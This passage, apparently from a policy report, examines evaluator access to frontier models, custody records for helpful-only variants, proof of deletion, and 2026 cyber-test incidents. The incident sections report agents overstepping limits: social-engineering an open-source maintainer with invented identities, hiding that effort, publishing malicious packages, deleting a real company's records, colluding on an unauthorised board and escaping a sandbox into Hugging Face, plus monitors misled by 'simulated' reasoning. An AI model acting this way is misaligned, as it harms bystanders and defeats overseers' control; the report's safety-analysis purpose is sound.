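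Politico had described a delay in AISI's access, not a permanent refusal. Kelly (2026) went further in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, writing that AISI wouldn't be granted access to the companies' new models and naming three that had launched on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Even a delay could prevent AISI from testing a model before release if the American review lasted until launch day.

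The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give AISI early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, which relayed the report (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in an official statement that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", according to The Indian Express. This confirms that AISI had access to new American models, but Argon is Google's, and the reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan didn't list all the models, so his statement doesn't establish that AISI received Mythos 5.1. Ministers had also never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond that model.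 Asked about the future, Narayan said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A developer that controls the servers its models run on can shut out both thieves and evaluators. This control let Anthropic obey the June order immediately. A copy of the weights on AISI's own machines would have protected AISI's testing from the dispute, but it would also have put a powerful model beyond the developer's control. A government worried about that would probably have forbidden the transfer.

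### Fewer holders or more checks

The US government has a reasonable security argument for testing first. If a new model can break into important systems, officials may want to repair those systems before another organisation can query the model. The senior official who spoke to Politico gave roughly this reason. The argument supports a short delay much better than keeping AISI out altogether, since every repair makes the model less dangerous to share.

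A second evaluator may catch what the first misses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a dangerous ability and each evaluator independently has a 30% chance of missing it. Two evaluators would both miss it 9% of the time, and three would all miss it 2.7% of the time. If each evaluator also has a 1% chance of losing the variant, the chance that at least one of three loses it is about 3%. Going from three evaluators to ten would raise the chance of a loss to 9.6%, but would reduce the chance that they all miss the ability by less than three percentage points.

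Each extra evaluator adds much less benefit than the last, but almost as much risk. Evaluators also make some of the same mistakes. If the developer gives them all the wrong checkpoint, or the model sandbags in a way that nobody can detect through an endpoint, ten evaluators could be as wrong as one. Three organisations with different methods would probably find more than ten that send similar questions to the same account. For example, one could fine-tune the model, one could have classified knowledge of threats, and one could work inside the company.

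A second government tester matters more when the first doesn't publish. The American institute, now called CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent head, according to an Associated Press story carried by N+, *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of AISI, its British counterpart. Some critics also fear that closer ties to the White House could let officials change or suppress its findings. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. If CAISSI had been the only government tester, outsiders might have had no government results.

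AISI also keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies. A second test that stays secret can still help those agencies, but no one else can use it to check the first.

### Sharing the test instead of the variant

Two institutes can test a model together without both becoming holders. One has the account and runs the model, while the other contributes questions, methods or staff, so the test adds no credentials. However, a faulty set-up or an unsuitable checkpoint affects both institutes' conclusions. If the visiting staff are foreign nationals, an order like the one in June might prevent them from using the model even on the host's computers.

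The second institute could send only its tests to the first institute and receive the scores. It would depend on the first to run them properly and would have to reveal its questions to another government. That may be acceptable between close allies for ordinary cyber tasks, but much less so for questions that reveal what an intelligence agency knows about a weapon.

Results are even easier to share. Scores are usually of little use to a thief, but they also give the other institute little to check. Full transcripts let it look for refusals, scoring errors and signs of poor elicitation. But transcripts from a helpful-only model may contain the instructions that safeguards exist to block, and nobody can revoke a transcript. Like the outside review of gpt-oss, reading transcripts can't replace a second attempt at elicitation, and this is the main weakness of both.

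The variant belongs to a company, so an agreement between two institutes can't by itself authorise them to share access or transcripts. Whether an institute may lend its account, invite a foreign colleague to use it or forward transcripts depends first on its contract with the developer. An institute bound by confidentiality terms like those OpenAI has published might need permission even to send a model's outputs to an ally. AISI's access also depends on voluntary agreements. The events of 2026 suggest that the US government may intervene even when the developer and the institute agree.

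Developers have a good reason to forbid institutes from sharing credentials. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed institutes similar to AISI. If AISI could lend its account to them, a developer might have eight governments using a helpful-only model but only one customer in its records. Separate accounts would let the developer cut off one institute without stopping the others, and see which one had sent a suspicious request.

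Institutes could also gain access in stages. One would test the variant and share its scores and methods, and a second would receive an account only if the first result was close to a danger threshold or conflicted with the developer's. This would limit extra access to cases where a second measurement is most likely to change a decision. It would not catch an ability that both the developer and the first institute had missed, so a few models would need a second full test even when their results agreed.

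## The chain of custody from creation to deletion

A developer can admit evaluators in stages only if it knows who already has access and to what. A custody record tracks this from a variant's creation to its deletion. Such records have no standard form. In a May 2026 report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), Hurel and colleagues found that decisions about access were still ad hoc and that no shared international standard existed for giving outsiders access to frontier models.

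### How the RUSI taskforce rated the risks

RUSI's taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025 for engineers, evaluators, security specialists and policy experts, some of them from frontier AI companies. Including those consulted individually, 39 experts contributed. Participants and other specialists then reviewed drafts of the report. Google supported the project and is one of the developers whose secrets the proposed controls would protect.

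The report covers only closed models tested by evaluation companies or independent researchers. Its ratings may not suit a government institute, which may have better-protected networks but is also a more attractive target for foreign intelligence services.

The taskforce sorted the dangers into seven categories and treated weaponisation as a possible outcome of them. It then rated how much each kind of access contributes to each danger. A high rating means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. A medium rating means the access helps significantly, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly. The table shows the ratings for three kinds of access.

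| Danger | Meaning | Querying the model | Reading weights and internals | Fine-tuning and other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone obtains a working copy, or trains an imitation on the model's answers | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model so that it no longer behaves as the developer intended | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
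| Safety bypass | Someone gets past the safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Sensitive material gets out by mistake | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Someone obtains an evaluator's password or key | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Access continues after it should have ended | Medium | Not applicable | High |
| Weaponisation (outcome) | Someone uses the model's abilities to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |

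Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model is the riskiest kind of access. They call the risk ratings indicative and want them refined with evidence from real evaluations.

Two of the ratings fit elicited variants badly. The matrix doesn't distinguish a helpful-only model from a protected one, so "medium" is probably too low for the risk that someone with query access to a helpful-only model will use it to cause harm. Rating access persistence "not applicable" makes sense if an evaluator reads the weights on the developer's machines, but an evaluator who takes a copy away can use it for as long as the copy exists.

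In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. A custody record could have listed everyone who had received a copy, but Meta couldn't have used it to get any copy back or, if all the copies were identical, to tell whose had leaked.

The report also divides responsibility for security controls. For each of seven dangers it lists technical, procedural and contractual controls, 21 groups in all. It assigns eight groups to the developer alone, including all the technical ones, 13 to the developer and evaluator jointly, and none to the evaluator alone. This division works well if the variant stays on the developer's servers, but much less well if the evaluator trains it on its own machines, where only the evaluator can manage backups and staff accounts. The list has no entry for model manipulation,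 which the matrix rates as a high risk for fine-tuning, although the list does recommend isolated fine-tuning as a control against safety bypass.

### Registering and handing over a variant

Whoever creates a variant should register it immediately. The entry needs to state which checkpoint the variant came from, who made it and why, which safeguards are missing, and where each copy is. It should also include a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of the file.

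*Unlearning at Scale* (2025), a paper on removing the influence of chosen data from a trained language model, shows how detailed such an entry could be. For each training run, the researchers' software records the settings, the computing environment and the hashes of the resulting model. It also locks every outside component to an exact version and does not run if one has changed.

A hash can't help anyone find a copy that someone has compressed or slightly altered, because those changes give the copy a different hash. *Unlearning at Scale* also warns that hashes don't protect against a dishonest operator who can replace both the file and its recorded hash. The developer can reduce this risk by giving the evaluator a copy of the hash on the day it creates the variant.

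The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits its signatories to keep a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores the weights of an unreleased model. On a plain reading, that includes a helpful-only version for as long as it exists. The rule doesn't mention adapters. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

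*AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes national registries in which developers would report qualifying models to a government before public deployment. Unlike a registry of copies, a national registry would not necessarily record where a model's copies are, and it might never include a variant that nobody intends to deploy.

Before handing over a file or opening an account, the developer should record its approval, and the evaluator should countersign it. The approval names the variant, the purpose, the people who may use it, what they may do with it and when their access ends. An approval can easily be too broad. For example, an evaluator that needs a model that doesn't refuse biology requests might receive one that never refuses anything, because the developer already has one. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators request only the access they need and that developers make it technically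 difficult to extract more.

The developer also has to check the recipient. Hurel and colleagues recommend a mandatory assessment of the evaluator's security before access begins. The EU code requires outside evaluators to have "appropriate" security protocols but doesn't define the term. It also commits developers to background checks on employees and contractors who could obtain unreleased weights. The duty to give outside evaluators adequate access doesn't override that commitment.

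A reasonable minimum is for the recipient to protect the variant at least as well as the developer does, though even that may not stop a determined government. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, estimates that security at frontier AI companies roughly matches level 3 on a scale by the research organisation RAND. That level is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders but not states. Any check of the recipient also covers only the day it is done, so it may miss a contractor who arrives later.

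When a file arrives, the evaluator calculates its fingerprint, compares it with the developer's and signs for the file. A match shows that the file arrived intact, but someone could still have copied it on the way. If the evaluator gets access through an account instead, each approved person's first login serves as the receipt, along with a few test questions to check that the endpoint is serving the expected kind of model.

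### Logging use, recording changes and closing accounts

Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators log and review sessions, but this can conflict with the EU code's limits on what developers may store. The two sides can follow both the recommendation and the limits by dividing the log. The developer records who connected, when, to which variant, and how many requests they sent. The evaluator keeps the questions and answers, and sends the developer a cryptographic hash of each day's transcripts so that it can show in any later dispute that it hasn't altered them.

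The divided log has weaknesses. If several people share a login, the developer can't tell which of them sent a request. Times and totals also don't show whether someone asked a dangerous question for the test or for their own purposes. When the model works as an agent, the information about what its commands did comes from the evaluation environment, so a third company may hold that log.

Fine-tuning creates a new variant, which needs its own entry that names its parent. Switching off a classifier belongs in the account's entry instead. Temporary edits to a model's internal activity leave no file, so the log is the only evidence that they happened. Intermediate files are the easiest to overlook. Training software may save an adapter after each pass through the data, so a run of 12 passes can produce 12 adapters even if the evaluator uses only one.

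When access ends, the developer should record when it closed each account and revoked each key, and the evaluator should confirm that its own software no longer connects. Hurel and colleagues recommend a checklist for ending access and a search for dormant accounts, in addition to automatic expiry. Automatic expiry matters most for short tests. The EU code has developers check access permissions at least every six months, so a three-week test could start and finish between two checks.

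People may remember to close a tester's personal account but forget a key stored in software. Companies often let one program log in to another with a digital token instead of a password. In a 2025 case that Hurel and colleagues cite, hackers stole tokens belonging to a sales chatbot made by Salesloft and used them to take large volumes of data from the Salesforce accounts of Salesloft's customers.

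### One variant over three weeks

In this invented example, a developer lets a private evaluator fine-tune a helpful-only model through the developer's service to test the model's hacking ability. The evaluator's team has three employees and a contractor, each with a personal key. The team's testing software uses a fifth key that all four know.

| Day | Event | Entry in the record | Who enters it |
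|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | The two sides agree on terms | Purpose, four named testers, access until the end of day 21 | Developer; evaluator countersigns |
| 1 | Access begins | Fingerprint of the base model; five keys; first login by each tester | Developer; evaluator confirms |
| 4 | Evaluator trains for 12 passes and chooses the eighth adapter | New variant V1, its parent, and fingerprints of the training file and chosen adapter | Developer; evaluator adds the purpose |
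| 10 | Contractor leaves at 5 p.m. | Time of departure; return of her laptop | Evaluator |
| 11 | Evaluator tells the developer at 9 a.m. | Her key closed at 9:20 a.m. with no use since her departure; shared key replaced at noon | Developer |
| 21 | Access ends | All keys expired automatically | Developer |
| 22 | Evaluator sends a trial request, which fails; developer deletes V1 | V1 deleted from storage and from the server that ran it | Both |
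| 36 | An engineer restoring an unrelated file finds an adapter in a backup from the night of day 4 | Deletion entry corrected; list of everyone who opened the backup | Developer |
| 37 | Developer destroys the backup and informs the evaluator | Time and method of destruction; evaluator's acknowledgement | Both |

After the contractor left, her own key worked for 16 hours and 20 minutes, and the shared key for 19 hours. Nobody used her own key in that time, so misuse of it is easy to rule out. Suppose the developer's log shows 3,000 requests made with the shared key overnight, when the testing software was running. The log can't show whether she sent any of them. The evaluator can compare the requests with its own record of the tests, and if all 3,000 match, she probably sent none. Keeping two separate logs can therefore limit the damage from a shared key, though sharing one is still a bad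 idea.

Neither log records what she copied before leaving. The evaluator can examine her laptop, but transcripts may also be on a personal device or in an email. She may remember some of the most sensitive information.

The adapter in the backup came from the fifth pass, not the eighth. The record listed only V1, so a search of the backups for V1's fingerprint would have missed it. When the developer recorded the deletion on day 22, it believed nothing remained, but the backup copy survived for another 15 days. A better entry would have listed all 12 adapters, with the note "deleted from two known locations, backups not yet checked".

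The incident is probably minor, because an adapter is useless without its base model and the backup's log may show that nobody else opened it. It would be far more serious if the evaluator had trained on its own machines, because its backup might contain the base model too. The developer would then learn of the backup only if the evaluator found it and chose to report it.

### Why nobody can prove deletion

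An evaluator can check that an account is closed by trying to use it. There is no similar test for deletion, because an inspector who finds an empty folder can't rule out copies of the file elsewhere.

Cryptographers have studied a simpler form of this problem, in which one person gives another an encrypted message and later asks for proof that the recipient has deleted it. *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) explains that with ordinary digital data, such proof can show only that the recipient deleted one copy. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) makes the same point about a company storing someone else's encrypted data, since a dishonest company can always copy the data undetectably, and better software can't prevent this.

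Quantum physics offers a way round it. Broadbent and Islam's *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019) shows how to encrypt a message into a quantum state, which generally can't be copied. To produce a certificate of deletion, the recipient must measure the state, which makes the message unrecoverable even if they later obtain the key. Broadbent and Islam compare this to returning a locked safe without ever having had the key.

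This would not solve the problem for an evaluator who has run a model, because running it requires using the key to turn the weights into ordinary data, which anyone can copy. The method could at best prove that an evaluator had returned a model unopened, and it would need quantum equipment that few organisations have.

Developers and evaluators therefore have to rely on substitutes:

- **Keep the variant at the developer.** The evaluator never has a copy of the weights to delete. It still has to trust the developer to delete the variant if the training data was secret.
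- **Destroy the key.** If every stored copy is encrypted, destroying the key makes them all unreadable, including forgotten backups. The EU code already calls for encryption of stored weights as appropriate, with the keys on a special security chip, and for decrypting weights only into memory that doesn't keep its contents. This fails if someone has already copied the key or the decrypted weights.
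- **Use a secure enclave.** Attestation can show that only approved software handled the variant, subject to the enclave's own weaknesses.
- **Require a signed statement.** A named person lists every place searched and every copy destroyed, and the contract lets the other side inspect. Hurel and colleagues include data destruction requirements among their contractual controls. A statement can't reveal a hidden copy, but it makes lying riskier.

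Keeping the variant at the developer is the strongest of these because it removes the need to prove that the evaluator deleted anything. If an evaluator must hold the weights, the next best choice is to encrypt them from the first day. If the backup in the example had stored the forgotten adapter encrypted, destroying the key on day 22 would have made the adapter unreadable.

Deleting a variant too early makes it impossible to repeat the test if the evaluator's result surprises the developer. The developer could keep an encrypted copy until both sides have accepted the results, with a fixed date for destroying the key. The fingerprint and the custody record should last longer, since neither would help anyone rebuild the model.

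### Lessons from the transfer of dangerous pathogens

American laboratories already follow rules when they send each other dangerous germs and toxins, such as anthrax bacteria or ricin. Under eCFR's *§ 121.16 Transfers*, a federal agency must authorise most transfers in advance, and the recipient must be registered for that particular agent or toxin. The sender usually needs registration too. The authorisation lasts 30 days but lapses immediately if the facts behind it change. The recipient has two business days to report that the package has arrived, and must alert the government at once if it is more than 48 hours late.

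The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2021) adds that the recipient must verify the contents and immediately report any discrepancy. It requires chain-of-custody paperwork when a laboratory sends material to another area for packing, but not when the laboratory packs it itself. The program's *FAQ* explains that a package counts as received only when the intended recipient takes possession of it, not when it is delivered to the building.

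The Federal Select Agent Program is a large system for relatively few transfers. At the end of 2024 it had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 people with approved access. During the year it barred 18 people after FBI checks, carried out 196 inspections and approved 231 transfers. Laboratories completed 188 transfers that year. APHIS, the agricultural agency that helps run the programme and is therefore assessing its own system, says that few incidents were reported and none resulted in a significant risk to public health or agriculture.

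AI developers could adopt several of these rules with little effort. If approval lapsed whenever the facts changed, the contractor's departure on day 10 would have required a new approval for the rest of the team, and someone would probably have thought of the shared key sooner. Laboratories also have to report a theft or loss even if they later recover the material, and follow up with a written form within seven days, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. A similar rule would have required the developer to report the adapter in the backup, even though it had done no apparent harm. Over time, such reports would provide the evidence missing from RUSI's ratings and estimates of the risk from additional holders.

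The independent authority would be harder to reproduce. The pathogen programme sees both sides of a transfer and can inspect either laboratory. A developer and an evaluator usually keep their record between themselves, so outsiders don't learn of a gap in it that both prefer to hide.

The comparison fails when it comes to counting, which can reveal a missing vial but not a copied file. The programme defines a loss as a failure to account for an agent or toxin. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so every copy in the registry is still accounted for and every fingerprint matches. The 48-hour rule wouldn't help either, because a file copied in transit still arrives on time.

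A thief might need only a tiny sample of a pathogen, but growing more takes a laboratory, skill and time, while copying a model file takes only storage space. Inspectors who watch a laboratory destroy its entire stock of a toxin can be fairly confident that little remains elsewhere, but watching someone wipe a disk gives much less assurance that no other copies exist.

The pathogen rules are therefore a good model for deciding who may receive a variant, when permission ends and what people must report, but a poor one for showing that nobody has taken a copy. They suit accounts better than weights because the developer can know how many accounts it has issued and take all of them back, as with vials.

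### What developers and institutes are known to do

Developers have made some of these steps public, mostly as commitments or in their own descriptions of what they do.

| Step | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Registration | Signatories of the EU code have committed to a registry of unreleased weights |
| Approval | OpenAI requires non-disclosure agreements and provides helpful-only models when an evaluation needs them |
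| Checks on recipients | The EU code calls for security protocols at evaluators and background checks on people who could obtain unreleased weights |
| Receipt | No developer or institute appears to have described a procedure |
| Logged use | OpenAI monitors all use of GPT-6 Astra inside the company; Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai say they don't log evaluators' inputs and outputs |
| New variants | OpenAI has described how it fine-tuned gpt-oss, but not how it tracks the resulting files |
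| Revocation | Anthropic shut off Mythos 5 for everyone in June 2026, though it reportedly took longer to find outsiders using Mythos Preview through a vendor |
| Deletion and proof of it | No developer or institute appears to have published a certificate or procedure for an elicited variant |

The commitments in the EU code don't show that a company has carried them out. Anthropic's shutdown is stronger evidence because customers could see that the models had stopped working, but it shows only that the company can close every account at once, not that it can single out the right one to close.

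Less is known about the government institutes. Neither AISI nor its American counterpart appears to have said publicly how it records elicited variants, which staff or contractors can use them, or what happens to them afterwards. They may follow strict procedures that they keep secret for security reasons. An institute could still publish a blank copy of its custody record to show what it tracks without revealing where any variant is.

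## What went wrong in the evaluations of 2026

In several cyber tests in 2026, models attacked computers belonging to outsiders even though the developer knew exactly where the variant was and who was using it. The known incidents resulted from test networks with too much outside access, vague instructions, and too little monitoring, not from theft of a model.

### AISI's test of 25 to 28 July

In July, AISI compared an existing cyber range with a new one. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent takes many steps towards a goal, such as finding protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it tested seven models in 122 runs. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the agents open internet access, because a capable human attacker would have that access too. AISI says these choices were common practice in frontier evaluations.

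In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and acted on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but the runs weren't independent. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by a single agent, so the 21% figure is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would misbehave from a fresh start.

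That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent tried to make its earlier activity look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code.

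On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving a test system. By then, agents had been acting against outsiders for about three days. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation while it ran. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within about an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models.

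AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. It notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and published its account on 4 August.

### AISI's account of the causes

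AISI thinks the agents acted as they did to complete the task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, but nobody had told them to avoid social engineering or limit their internet use either. Such restrictions hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

The task was also very hard, and in some runs a configuration error made it look impossible. The prompt in those runs led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. The error doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

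AISI had given agents open internet access in the tests designed to bring out their hacking ability, so that they could download tools. All its other evaluations already used fine-grained network controls. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

The agents reached outsiders through a connection that AISI had deliberately given them, so this wasn't an escape from a sandbox. AISI had isolated the agents from its other internal systems, and no agent tried to break into those.

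On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of Mythos 5's behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. They gave the model a summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful, according to *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked, it said that attacking would harm real people. Editing the summary to say that the target was a real person unrelated to the test didn't reduce the rate of attacks.

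Mythos 5 often reasoned that the targets it attacked were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, a model could explain away almost anything it did in a test.

When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). AISI built a separate evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios to measure how readily models attack bystanders, and found similar behaviour in models from other developers. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's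 *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* gives the rate as 29.2% of runs, up from 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI had designed the faulty test and Anthropic had trained the model, so both were partly investigating themselves. When AISI disclosed the incident, it said that it intended to work with METR on an independent review and that the two were still deciding the review's scope.

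### Anthropic's four incidents and Irregular's part

Anthropic found three incidents of its own by scanning about 141,000 old transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while gathering material for METR, it discovered that the scan had missed a set of tests with internet access. Those tests included a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January 2026. A much wider search then found no other case of similar or greater severity.

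In each test, Claude had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Anthropic says the prompts told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. The four incidents involved seven runs:

- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
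- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Four runs attacked the same company.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

These incidents had more serious effects than AISI's. The models got into real systems, and two of the organisations Anthropic contacted hadn't noticed anything until then, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on how companies buy such tests. But Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide their actions or work with other agents, both of which happened in AISI's test.

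At first Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that the internet around them was simulated. It changed its mind in September. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs, one at a time and without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task, but it still thinks the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

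The outside partner that built all four evaluations was probably Irregular. OpenAI disclosed a similar incident from a test with Irregular, according to SC Media. The test environment should have been isolated but could reach the internet, and the fictional target's name matched a real domain. OpenAI's model attacked the real site. Irregular later said that its customers' public disclosures all stemmed from the same problem in one evaluation scenario. That fits the mistaken target in the Opus 4.7 case well, but it's less clear how one scenario could account for all four of Anthropic's incidents.

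The Indian Express reports that Meta, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also disclosed undesired behaviour by agents. Kumari groups an incident involving Meta's Muse Spark with those that exposed weaknesses in test environments and access controls. If Meta and Google were among the customers Irregular was referring to, a single faulty scenario affected at least four large developers. Their disclosures alone don't establish that this happened, or show who held each model and ran its environment.

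### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI's most serious incident happened in an internal test. In July, its agents escaped an isolated evaluation through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the test environment with packages, then broke into Hugging Face's production systems. SC Media reports that Hugging Face recovered a record of roughly 17,600 agent actions, and that the campaign involved four accounts on four outside services.

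METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to understand how the evaluation was scored.

The break-in took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, according to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident. OpenAI worked out on 20 July, about a week after the break-in, that agents from its own test had probably been responsible.

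AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, and the partner that built Anthropic's tests had left it on by mistake. OpenAI had blocked it, but its agents got through using a flaw that nobody knew about. Checking the settings before each run could therefore have prevented Anthropic's incidents but not OpenAI's.

### Who held the model and who was watching

The table shows who controlled each part of the tests. Some entries are inferences, because the public accounts mostly describe what the models did and include few details about where the weights were.

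| Incident | Who held the weights | Who turned safeguards off | Who provided the environment | Who noticed | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's July test | Probably Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI, as a trusted partner of the developers | AISI | AISI's security team | AISI |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Anthropic | Anthropic | An outside partner, probably Irregular | Anthropic, by searching transcripts | Anthropic |
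| OpenAI's test with Irregular | Probably OpenAI | Unclear | Irregular | Unclear | OpenAI |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI, if any were off | OpenAI | Hugging Face noticed the attack; OpenAI traced it to its agents | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI |

The developers probably held the weights throughout, but that did nothing to stop the attacks. Moving the weights to AISI's machines or into an enclave would have made little difference to the July incident if the agents' commands had still taken effect on a network open to the internet.

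Anthropic said its internal systems would have immediately flagged the behaviour in AISI's test, according to The Indian Express. Yet AISI's own security team found the incident. This may be because Anthropic doesn't store evaluators' traffic, which could have left only AISI able to see the attack in progress.

The incidents provide little evidence about the dangers of models specially trained to bring out hacking ability. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had their classifiers switched off, but AISI doesn't describe retraining either model or removing its refusals. Mythos 5 attacked real people even though it had been through Anthropic's alignment training. A helpful-only model might be more willing to do so, and a model fine-tuned on one narrow skill might cause less trouble outside that skill, but these tests didn't compare them.

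Removing the classifiers mattered, because Anthropic tested its safeguards on the first three of its incidents and found that the classifiers used with Fable 5 would have blocked all three. But leaving them on would have spoiled the evaluations. A separate monitor could avoid this by allowing attacks on the mock network and blocking those aimed anywhere else.

That monitor would have to assess the agent's actions as well as what it writes about its plans. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. Other monitors, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

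### Closing networks and watching tests as they run

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. On 1 October it announced that it had made three promised changes, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The changes follow closely from the causes it had identified in August.

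| What went wrong in July | What AISI promised |
|---|---|
| Agents had internet access by default | Fine-grained network controls, and a specific justification for any internet access |
| Nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran | Monitoring that can flag or block an action outside the test's limits while it is happening |
| The design relied on the models to behave, and some tasks looked impossible | Limits set in advance on what a misbehaving model could do, and checks that each task has a permitted solution |

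The first two changes would probably have made the biggest difference. A restricted network might have kept the agents from reaching GitHub, and live monitoring could have shortened the incident, which lasted about three days. AISI also said in August that it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour, which is worth doing given how long Anthropic's January incident went undetected.

Anthropic added live monitoring and hardened the environments in which it trains and tests models. Outside partners must now meet its requirements before they run its pre-release models without cyber safeguards, so control of these variants depends partly on how well the partners run their environments. Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations for a time, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Evaluators whose own environments were sound may have lost access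 too.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three barriers: a sandbox that limits the model's privileges, a virtual machine that separates it from the underlying computer, and a network boundary around the whole cluster. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to get past these barriers or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone, so it also monitors models that use tools inside the company. These measures protect tests on OpenAI's own systems, so an evaluator that runs its own environment has to build equivalents.

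Irregular fixed the faulty scenario and notified the affected parties. It has since described further work on documenting how it sets up environments, rechecking them and sharing forensic evidence. SC Media argues that an evaluator should be able to tell a customer, months later, whether the customer's test used a configuration that turned out to be faulty. This information would be a useful addition to custody records, which usually track the model rather than the network around it.

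A record of the intended settings isn't enough. In Anthropic's tests, it would have listed internet access as off. The operator would also need to try connecting to an outside address before each run and record that the attempt failed. This check takes seconds and would probably have exposed the misconfiguration. It would not have revealed the unknown flaw that let OpenAI's agents out, so live monitoring would still have been necessary.

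### The Australian guidance of 12 November

*Securing AI testing environments*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, covers higher-risk cyber tests in which a model can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests in which someone has reduced or disabled the model's safeguards. It doesn't cover environments where agents do ordinary work.

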